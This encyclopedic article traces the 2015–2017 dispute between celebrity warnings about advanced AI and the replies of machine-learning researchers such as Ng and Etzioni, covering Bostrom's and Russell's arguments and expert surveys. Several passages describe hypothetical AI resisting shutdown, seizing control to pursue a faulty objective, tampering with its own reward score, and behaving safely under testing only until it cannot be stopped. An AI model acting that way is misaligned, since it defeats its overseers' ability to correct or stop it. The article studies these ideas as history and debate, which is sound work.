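# Machine-learning researchers' backlash against billionaires' AI warnings, 2015–2017

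## The warnings of 2014 and 2015 and the field they reached

In 2014 and early 2015, several famous people outside artificial intelligence (AI) research warned publicly that advanced AI could endanger humanity. The best known were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX; the physicist Stephen Hawking; and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. Between 2015 and 2017, many prominent people in the AI field told the public not to worry. They included Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu; Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle; the roboticist Rodney Brooks; and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook.

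The dispute was about AI risk, which here means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable, lasting catastrophe. The term excludes harms from systems already in use, such as a self-driving car crash.

### The warnings

Much of the argument behind the warnings came from *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published on 3 July 2014 (EA Forum, *Superintelligence (book)*). Years earlier, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom had defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The book became a best-seller, which surprised people because it is dense analytic philosophy. Khatchadourian (2015) credited Bostrom less with new ideas than with bringing rigour to a messy set of old ones in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile for the New Yorker.

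*Taking superintelligence seriously*, an admiring review by Brundage (2015), divides the book into three parts: how superintelligence might arise, why the default result would probably be catastrophe, and what people might do about it. The middle part rests on two claims. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A mind as able as Einstein's could, without contradiction, want only to count blades of grass. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, among them staying in existence, keeping the goal unaltered and acquiring resources. Together, the two theses mean that a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal would tend to compete with people for resources and resist correction, whatever the goal was.

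Bostrom also thought that a machine able to improve its own design might quickly pass human ability, a claim that drew more doubt. Brundage reports that the economist Robin Hanson could not see how one project would outrun the rest of the world, because innovation is spread over so many hands. Hanson's objection concerns the speed of the change, and a slower change would still leave the problem of the badly chosen goal. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, questioned whether AI would reach superintelligence at all. He suggested that research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, leaving computers about as smart as people but with quicker access to knowledge. Bengio offered this as a possibility, since nobody knew enough to do more than make informed guesses. Bostrom did not say that superintelligent machines were close. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are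 Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, quote his disclaimer that the argument does not depend on being "on the threshold of a big breakthrough".

Musk had been reading the book when he made his first widely reported remark, as Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, noted for ABC News. On 3 August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also reproduces a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

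On 24 October, Musk spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When an audience member asked him about AI, he guessed that it was humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He also said that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". That phrase stuck, and Kedmey (2014) used it in the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*.

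Hawking followed with a warning in a BBC interview, which Rappler dates to 2 December 2014. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," he said. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* records that the interviewer had asked about his new communication system, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. Hawking praised such primitive forms of AI but feared a machine that redesigned itself at an ever increasing rate while people, limited by slow biological evolution, fell behind.

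Gates followed on 28 January 2015 in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, which Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reported that day. A user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and Gates replied, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* printed his full answer. He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well, but would become a worry a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

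Apart from the tweets, all of these warnings were short replies to questions. None of the three men was setting out a case, and the public mostly heard the conclusion without the reasoning, which was in Bostrom's book.

They also differed from one another. Musk and Gates were billionaires from the technology industry, but Hawking was a celebrity scientist and not a billionaire, so the label "the billionaires' warnings" does not quite fit. Gates put the trouble decades away, while Musk called the bad outcome "increasingly probable" and gave no date. Critics still usually answered them as a group. In November 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), treated Hawking and Musk as the latest voices of an old mythology and called their way of talking a "silly way of expressing anxiety" about where technology was going. Hawking had not yet given the BBC interview,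 but he had been making similar comments since at least June. People who shared the worry also grouped them together. The abstract of a 2015 lecture by Stuart Russell, which Krakovna (2015) posted for the Future of Life Institute in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, opens with "dire warnings" from Hawking, Musk and Gates and then promises the argument that the news reports had mostly lacked.

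### Russell's argument

Russell matters here because he was clearly an insider. He was a professor of computer science at Berkeley and had written the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig of Google. In January 2015 he drafted the open letter on AI organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark.

His argument starts from how engineers ordinarily build AI. The designer specifies an objective, usually a number to maximize or minimize, and the machine searches for the actions that do that best. Suppose someone tells a self-driving car to get them to an airport 25 miles away as fast as possible. The trip takes 30 minutes at 50 miles an hour and 12 minutes at 125. If the objective includes only travel time, the faster trip is better, however dangerous it is to pedestrians. The passenger cared about pedestrians, and about arriving without being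 sick, but thought these too obvious to mention.

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, describes the general problem as one in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A system that optimises a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because it loses nothing by doing so. If a little more speed requires a large loss of safety, and the objective counts only speed, the system will give up any amount of safety to get it. When people value one of the neglected variables, the solution that best meets the objective may be terrible by their standards.

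A more capable machine can do more damage with a bad objective because it finds more ways to pursue it, including ways its designers never considered. Some of these may involve keeping the designers from interfering. Russell's slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) include the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a machine with almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct.

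A highly intelligent machine would probably know what its owner meant, but it would not necessarily act on that knowledge. A machine built to minimise travel time could understand its passenger's horror and still have no term for it in its objective. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell suggested letting the machine infer its objective from what people do. With this method, called "inverse reinforcement learning", a household robot that watches its owner get up and grind coffee beans every morning would learn that the owner values coffee. Russell did not claim that this solved the problem. People disagree about values, and it is hard to prove anything about a machine that can rewrite its own program.

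The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which also uses the airport example, lists three things that film plots add and the argument does not need: "consciousness, evil, and robots". A program with an internet connection could pose the danger without feeling anything. Yet news coverage compared the warnings to films from the start. The report of Hawking's interview that Rappler ran likened his scenario to the "Terminator" movies.

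Well-informed people shared the confusion. In the discussion that followed Lanier's essay, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters, since being smart is not the same as wanting something. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, agreed that the two are different. But MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) describes a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would do better with more computers, and better still if nobody could stop it, so it would have reason to take control even without any lust for power.

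The argument gives a reason to think that a very capable machine with a fixed, faulty objective would be dangerous, but it does not show that anyone can build a machine that capable soon, or that engineers would fail to notice and correct the fault in weaker versions first. Much of the later disagreement was over those two points.

### What AI could do in 2015

Progress in deep learning made the subject topical. A deep-learning system is a large network of simple computing units arranged in layers. Engineers show it many examples, such as labeled photographs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's answers match the labels. By 2015 such networks could label images and transcribe speech well enough for everyday products, including Facebook's face recognition and smartphone assistants. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) says that the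 results had repeatedly surprised researchers and that Google, Facebook and IBM were investing heavily.

The most striking demonstration was DQN, a network from Google's DeepMind laboratory that learned to play Atari video games. It received only the picture on the screen and the instruction to raise the score, and within hours it played many of the games better than people. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," Russell told Quanta Magazine. He also said that DQN did badly at games that require a long plan. A person can plan to fetch a key and unlock a door, and work out the individual steps later, but DQN could only choose the next movement of the joystick.

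General reasoning was therefore a long way off, and hardly anyone serious denied it. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) wrote of "slow, yet steady progress" on separate pieces of intelligence and "surprisingly little progress" on general intelligence. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was a former president. Khatchadourian observed that AI systems could barely guide robots to open doors. MIRI cited a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI.

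The two camps largely agreed about what current AI systems could do, but drew different conclusions. Many practitioners (people who research or build AI systems, in universities or companies) thought face recognisers were so far from superintelligence that they could set the question aside. Russell thought two or three problems remained unsolved, including planning, and could not say what major obstacle would remain once researchers had solved them. Brundage complained that newspaper critics kept answering Musk and Gates by citing the limits of current systems. This missed Bostrom's point that making superintelligent machines safe might itself take decades.

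### Concern before the celebrities

Worry about machines beyond human control is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, who founded much of computer science, said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", a passage Russell quotes to audiences in *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came very close to Russell's argument when he wrote that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Five years later the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, an idea Hawking in effect repeated to the BBC.

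Few working researchers did much with these ideas. Russell included a section titled "What if we do succeed?" in the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, because people in AI did not seem to be thinking about the question. In 2008–09, Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, convened a panel of researchers on the long-term future of AI. That panel became the model for a planned century of periodic studies at Stanford.

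Horvitz was less alarmed than Musk but did not dismiss the risks of AI, so the debate did not simply divide a worried public from a complacent field. A few days before Gates wrote on Reddit, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*, Horvitz had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks. That October he and Dietterich noted that the prominent people raising the alarm came "mostly from outside of computer science", and doubted that an intelligence explosion fitted what the field knew about computational complexity. In the same article they treated the airport example as a real engineering problem and remarked that many stories of runaway superintelligence were variations on it. They also told computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control even if they judged the risk very small and far off.

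Musk followed his warnings with money, giving $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute in January 2015 and co-founding the AI laboratory OpenAI that December. This makes the effect of his fame harder to judge, because a messenger effect is a change in how people receive a claim that is due to who makes it, not to its content or the funds that come with it. Opinions differ on whether the messenger effect helped or hurt acceptance of AI risk among practitioners. The celebrities may have hurt it by linking a technical argument to demons and the Terminator in the minds of the people best placed to act on it. They may have helped by making a subject that the field had mostly left to philosophers respectable, or at least unavoidable. Or they may have mattered little, because researchers who later changed their minds did so for other reasons, such as advances in what AI systems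 could do.

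## Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Perhaps the best-known reply to the warnings came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming Baidu's chief scientist. Ng said worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He repeated the comparison for at least two years, and its meaning shifted over that time.

### The remark from 2015 to 2017

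The longest version of Ng's comparison is in *The case against killer robots*, an interview with the news site Fusion, later renamed Splinter. It was online by 27 February 2015, when Siegel (2015) shared it on the robotics site Robohub. Ng said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In a few hundred years, he said, people might have settled Mars and pollution there might be killing them, and someone might ask how he could fail to care. He answered that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know.

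The reporter brought Musk and Hawking into the article, describing them as people who did not know today's technology well and whose talk of extinction exasperated Ng. Ng's quotes mention neither man. The interview is therefore better evidence of how journalists framed the dispute than of what provoked Ng. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander complained that articles repeatedly set Musk, Hawking and Gates against the same few researchers, usually including Ng, and left out the researchers who were worried about AI risk.

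Early in 2016 Ng answered a question on Quora about whether AI was an existential threat. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he made the comparison again and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He also said that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom". In the Fusion interview he had explained his own choice of work, but here he argued that other people's worry was a mistake that wasted resources.

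Ng was milder on 9 March 2016 at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that he applied his Mars comparison to "killer robots" but granted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. He did not "object to people starting committees to study this", but he did not want to sit on one. In a talk a year later, summarised in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Andrew Ng* (2017), he said the worry was only "a little bit like" worrying about Mars.

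People who took AI risk seriously disagreed about what Ng meant. In the replies to a forum post, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI ("unfriendly AI") concerns*, one reader thought Ng had said only that he knew of no productive way to work on the problem. Another replied that Ng had compared it to a task that would be absurd to work on, which implied that the worry was absurd too. The Fusion interview fits the first interpretation fairly well, but the Quora answer does not.

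### The argument behind the joke

Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No path leads from present software to "evil" machines.
2. Human-level AI needs new ideas and may be centuries away.
3. Nobody knows how to work on the problem productively now.
4. So the problem should wait.

Ng saw no path to evil machines because he distinguished intelligence from consciousness. He told Fusion that computers were becoming more intelligent, in the sense that speech recognition and self-driving cars are intelligent, but that most of the people he talked to did not think the field was heading towards "sentience and consciousness".

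Russell agreed with Ng about evil machines. His *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* calls the spontaneously evil machine of novels and films "vanishingly unlikely" and adds that engineers could do nothing about one anyway. He worried instead about machines with faulty objectives, which could do harm without being conscious. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, had drawn the same distinction in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* in December 2014, two months before the Fusion interview. Ng was probably right that software would not turn evil, but that does not answer Russell's argument about faulty objectives.

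On Quora, Ng wrote more broadly that he saw no "realistic path to AI threatening humanity", whether or not the AI was evil. He explained that almost all the economic value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, which means training on labeled examples. The supply of those examples limits what a system can learn. A program that labels photographs makes no plans that could go wrong. Muehlhauser did not dispute this, but he contrasted the simple systems of the day with future ones that would make and carry out plans by themselves. The disagreement was therefore about how far away those future systems were, and whether that mattered.

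### How far away

The Fusion reporter asked Ng whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years if progress simply continued, and noted that Ng did not answer yes or no. Ng said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He gave the example of English-to-Chinese translation systems, which had by then "read" nearly all existing parallel text, meaning text available in both languages. That is far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet the systems translated much worse than people who had seen a small fraction of it. Ng concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

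The example shows that people got much more out of each sentence than the software did, but not that a machine has to learn as people do to translate as well as they do. A less efficient learner might catch up with more data or a different kind of data. Parallel texts are a tiny part of all writing, and Ng described a way past this shortage in his Quora answer. He said he was excited about unsupervised learning, which can use far more data because nobody has to label it. At Structure Data, he also expected more from other kinds of learning than from supervised learning. These included the kind behind the Google program that had won at the board game Go the night before.

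A need for new ideas does not imply a wait of centuries either. Russell also thought that human-level AI needed several breakthroughs, noting that there was no practical method for inventing a concept such as "electron", or a high-level action such as "write slides for tomorrow's lecture". But he inferred that nobody could date the result, and called precise estimates "foolhardy". Ng similarly said on Quora that everyone hoped for a breakthrough, and "none of us can predict when there will be one". That is hard to reconcile with confidence that the danger was hundreds of years off, and AI has since moved much faster than such an estimate would suggest. The machine-learning researcher David McAllester, whom Slate Star Codex quotes, preferred an estimate of between five and five hundred years, which he had heard from John McCarthy, one of the field's founders.

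Russell liked to illustrate the danger of confident denial with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can fail to foresee an imminent breakthrough. But it is only one case, and Russell picked it because Rutherford was wrong; plenty of experts who saw no way to make some invention were right. Szilard also needed several more years to demonstrate a chain reaction in his laboratory.

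A common reply to arguments like Ng's is that superintelligence might arrive early. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections to AI risk, lists this kind of argument under "Too Far" and answers that it ignores a "non-zero possibility" of earlier development. That reply is weak as it stands, because almost anything has a non-zero possibility. The chance has to be large enough to justify the effort of preparing, and how large depends on how long the preparation would take.

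### How long preparation takes

Ng's argument moves from the date of the danger to the date at which work should start, and leaves out the time that the work itself needs. If a danger is *T* years away and a solution takes *L* years, work has to start within *T* − *L* years. A danger 100 years away that takes 30 years to solve leaves 70 years of slack. But suppose that *T* is uncertain, with one chance in ten that the danger arrives within 30 years. Anyone who waits then runs a one-in-ten risk of being late already. (These figures are only for illustration.)

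Muehlhauser had made this case before Ng spoke. He and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but they wanted research to begin anyway because they thought a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), a reply that names Ng, Russell asks whether people who detected a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start on a solution. He answers that they would start at once, because they could not know how long the work would take. Russell did not argue that human-level AI was close either, and wrote in Scientific American that there were "probably decades" in which to plan.

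This reply works only if the date is uncertain. If human-level AI had been certain to take at least 300 years, researchers could safely have put off several decades of preparation, and Ng would have been right. But he never claimed such certainty, and his original remark included the words "I don't know."

The asteroid comparison also has a weakness. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and they know that the basic task is to push it off course. In 2015 nobody could describe the supposedly dangerous machine in anything like that detail. The comparison supports starting early on a problem that people know how to attack, and Ng denied that AI risk was such a problem.

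### Russell's version of Mars

Russell also used the Mars comparison to make the opposite point. In a short version on his January 2017 slides, he compared AI research to a hugely expensive move to Mars "with no plan for what to breathe". In the essay and the 2019 article, the planners have also forgotten food and drink.

He had two complaints about Ng's original analogy. First, worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds silly partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments were spending huge sums to make AI more capable, and Ng's job was to spend some of that money. Second, settlers would see overpopulation build up slowly and could deal with it as it came, but they would have no such chance if they arrived without air.

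Russell's version also makes an assumption, which is that the trouble starts on arrival. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, with many small accidents along the way, will find overpopulation the closer match. Ng could also fairly have said that in 2015 nobody knew how to build the kind of AI Russell was worried about. The two comparisons mostly restate what each man already believed about how quickly and suddenly AI would progress. But Russell adds a point about intent, which is that a distant problem deserves more attention if people are paying to bring it closer than if they might stumble into it.

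### Whether anyone could start

Ng's argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody could do useful work yet. If that was true, starting early would have achieved nothing, even if human-level AI was only 30 years away. But if useful work was already possible, distance alone was a poor reason to wait unless human-level AI was certain to be very far off.

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) answered with a long list of research they thought worthwhile. In his 2017 slides, Russell responded to the complaint that control of very advanced AI is hard to work on by proposing work on something simpler, such as a personal assistant or a smart home. He also suggested simulated worlds in which a machine could cause a disaster without hurting anyone.

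One of Russell's main starting points came partly from Ng. In 2000 the two men wrote a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, the method Russell later recommended to Quanta Magazine for inferring people's goals from their behavior. Russell explains that the plain method has two shortcomings. A robot that watches its owner make coffee might learn the goal of having coffee itself, when its goal should be for its owner to have some, but this is easy to fix. The harder problem is that watching is a slow way to learn, because a person quietly making coffee does not show the robot where the spare beans are or what to do about a pot left on the heat.

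Russell and his colleagues therefore recast the problem as a two-player game between a person and a robot. The robot is scored on how well the person does by the person's own standards, but only the person knows what those standards are. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask questions.

The same set-up gives the robot a reason to leave its off-switch alone. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing 10 points. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it leaves the switch working, and the owner stops the plan only when it is bad, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. The robot does better by letting its owner decide, because the owner knows something the robot does not. The advantage disappears if the robot is sure its plan is good,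 and it shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. Russell claims the result only for simple cases, under assumptions he calls "reasonable (if not strictly true)".

By early 2017 there was something to work on, and one of the ideas behind it was 17 years old. It was much less clear whether this work would help with the machines that eventually mattered, and that doubt was the better argument for waiting. Another Slate Star Codex post from 2015 illustrated it with an example that came from an argument with the blog's readers. If Alan Turing had tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box, away from German spies. Work on AI risk in 2015 might one day look just as quaint.

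Alexander replied that the aim was to find problems that would affect whole classes of machine, and that nobody was proposing to write the safety code for a machine of 2075. His clearest example was "wireheading". A system that learns by maximising a reward signal can often get more reward by taking over the source of the signal than by doing its task. He remembered a program that bred pieces of code, selecting them by their test scores, and ended up with one that set its own score to an absurdly high number. He could not find the source for this, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the logic applies to any system that learns from rewards, whatever the rest of its design. Researchers in 2015 already had such systems to study, whereas Turing could not have known what a computer network would look like.

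Researchers would still learn things from real systems that they could not learn from theory. McAllester, who took the danger seriously, expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to provide "an excellent test bed" for ways of keeping later machines friendly. Alexander objected that weak machines might pass tests that strong ones would fail. A machine told to cure cancer does best by looking for medicines while people can still shut it down. Once they cannot, it may have more drastic options, and earlier tests would not have shown how it would use them. He also feared that the step from human-level to superhuman AI might take days or months, leaving little time for testing.

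These are reasons not to rely on testing alone, but they do not show that theory done decades ahead would be the right theory. Alexander himself was more than 95 percent confident that AI would eventually become powerful enough for human survival to depend on its goals, but only about 50 percent confident that useful research was already possible. He and Ng disagreed less on that second question than the jokes on both sides suggest.

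Alexander thought even odds were good enough because the cost was so low. By his reckoning, the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from a single fight as the world had ever spent on AI risk. Ng gave no figures when he complained on Quora about misallocated resources, and it is hard to see how such a small field could have taken much from anything else. Ng had good reason to stay off the committees, since he had other work and no ideas to contribute, but at Structure Data he more or less said that this was no reason for everyone else to stay off them.

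### What Ng worried about

In all of these appearances, Ng named job losses as the more serious problem. He told Fusion that smart machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers. At Structure Data he expected AI to replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested that the government might pay everyone a basic income. He doubted that the United States was ready for one, and thought that paying people to study might work better. Ng had co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses, and he wrote on Quora that he hoped such courses would be part of the solution. By 2017 he was saying that the hype about evil AI whitewashed the problem of lost jobs, and that Silicon Valley ought to own up to it.

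Ng did want people to prepare early for job losses. He called for a new safety net and changes to education before most of the losses had happened, although he had no proven program for either. He treated this risk differently because he could already see the software that would take the jobs, whereas he saw none that would threaten humanity, a view he still held in 2023. In January 2017 he joined people who disagreed with him at the Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar in California, which Musk helped to fund. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists sessions on superintelligence and technical safety research, but it places Ng on the panel about how AI was changing work.

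## Oren Etzioni's survey and the reply by Dafoe and Russell

Oren Etzioni polled senior researchers on when they expected superintelligent AI. In September 2016 he announced that experts did not think it was a threat to humanity, though he had not asked them about that. About six weeks later, Stuart Russell, who had answered the poll, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe published a reply that made this criticism and several others.

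### The essay of December 2014

Etzioni had worked on AI for more than 20 years and was a professor at the University of Washington. He also ran the Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen had formed in 2014 to work on the benefits of AI and, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, to counter the message that AI menaces humanity. Rebutting Musk and Hawking fit that second purpose.

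Etzioni argued against the popular fear of AI in *AI Won't Exterminate Us — It Will Empower Us*, an essay that appeared in the online magazine Backchannel within about a week of Hawking's BBC interview. Most of it is reproduced in *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), a post on the blog The Dragon's Tales. Etzioni thought the fear was wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy", assuming that a smart computer would form its own goals and have its own will. He compared this to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. Computer viruses act by themselves but are not intelligent, he wrote, whereas Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was good at its narrow task but had no autonomy.

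Intelligence and autonomy are indeed different, and a program that only answers questions is safer than one that acts. But Russell's argument does not require a machine that picks its own goals. The car that races to the airport at 125 miles an hour is pursuing the goal its passenger gave it. Readers raised this objection in a forum thread about the essay, *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*. One wrote that the will people give a machine is "perfectly adequate to screw us over". Others pointed out that a general problem-solver can easily be turned into something that acts. A programmer can put it in a loop that reads the state of the world, gets the best next step from it, carries out that step and repeats. Self-driving cars already ran on such a loop in 2014.

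One reader in the thread was not satisfied with this answer. Though inclined to believe that general intelligence and autonomy come together, the reader thought that people making this claim had not supported it nearly rigorously enough, and that Etzioni was entitled to remain unpersuaded. According to the same thread, Etzioni had co-written one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety in 1994, although it was not about superintelligence. He was already familiar with the idea that software might do harm while carrying out instructions.

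Etzioni also wrote in the essay that "full artificial intelligence" was "far less likely" to emerge within 25 years than an asteroid was to strike the Earth and annihilate humanity. If an asteroid the size of the one that killed off the dinosaurs, about 66 million years ago, hits about once every 66 million years, the chance in any given 25 years is roughly one in 2.6 million. Etzioni put the chance of full AI far below that. He gave no calculation, so he may have meant it only as a figure of speech.

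As evidence that AI was at a very early stage, Etzioni wrote that software could not read an elementary school textbook or pass a fourth-grade science test. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes the passage. He ended by arguing that people who constrained AI out of unjustified fear might lose advances that would save lives.

Others soon treated the essay as representing the whole profession. In May 2015, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* observed that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, asked what "actual AI researchers" thought, and began its answer with Etzioni. His essay alone could not show what researchers in general thought, however well qualified he was.

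### Bostrom's talk in Phoenix

In early 2016, Nick Bostrom spoke to an audience of mostly computer scientists at the AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix, Arizona. The best account is *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016), by Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher at Duke University who had a grant funded by Musk's donation to the Future of Life Institute. Conitzer called Bostrom the most controversial speaker in recent memory. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others urged open-mindedness but, as far as Conitzer saw, did not endorse Bostrom's ideas.

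In a panel after the talk, Etzioni got supportive laughs when he pointed out that the talk had contained no data, though he quickly acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. Thomas Dietterich repeated his doubts about an intelligence explosion and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if people had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by immediately dwelling on all the ways to abuse it.

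Conitzer attributed the mood to the field's history. Researchers had made grand promises in the early decades, failed to keep them, and lost funding and reputation in the "AI winters" that followed. They had learned to avoid anything that looked like unsubstantiated hype. This history is relevant to whether celebrity messengers caused the backlash, because the caution Conitzer describes was decades older than Musk's tweets, and the people in Phoenix were objecting to a philosopher who had written a book.

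### The survey that Bostrom had used

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used data on opinions from a questionnaire that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked each respondent for the years by which "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, assuming that no great disruption held science back. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) gives the full account.

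They also asked respondents to suppose that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the median years and, in the last two columns, the average probability each group assigned to the two worst outcomes.

| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI by | 90% chance by | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
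|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, Thessaloniki, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 13% | 8% |
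| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 13% | 18% |

Respondents also estimated how likely it was that superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, would emerge within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median answer was 75 percent overall but 50 percent among the most-cited authors.

People at the Oxford conferences gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24 percent, while the most-cited authors gave it 8 percent. Even 8 percent is a high probability for the end of humanity, but the overall figure of 18 percent comes mostly from people who had chosen to attend events on general AI or the philosophy of AI, at least one of which was about the risks of AI.

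Etzioni complained that Bostrom relied on survey data collected in Greece. He named two of the four groups surveyed, the Thessaloniki conference and the Greek association, which supplied 69 of the 170 replies. He did not mention the other two, which supplied 101. He also wrote that Bostrom gave neither response rates nor the wording of the questions, but Müller and Bostrom's paper includes both.

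A better objection is that the Oxford survey overrepresented specialists in artificial general intelligence. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, notes that this was a small specialty whose members worked on building human-level machines, while most AI researchers worked on narrow tasks. These specialists were the most eager to reply, made up the largest group of respondents and gave the earliest dates. Slate Star Codex, a blog usually sympathetic to Bostrom, also criticized the survey for drawing too heavily on futurist conferences.

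Müller and Bostrom knew that skeptics might have chosen not to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI for decades, told them that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to answer. Only three did, and the two from the most-cited list expected HLMI sooner than their group's median. Three answers provide almost no information about the views of the 376 people who never replied.

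### Eighty answers to one question

In early March 2016, shortly after the Phoenix conference, the AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows. The society elects fellows for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years, so this sample was more senior and mainstream than most of Müller and Bostrom's. The questionnaire quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

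Eighty fellows replied, or 41 percent. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records the answers as percentages, which convert exactly into people.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
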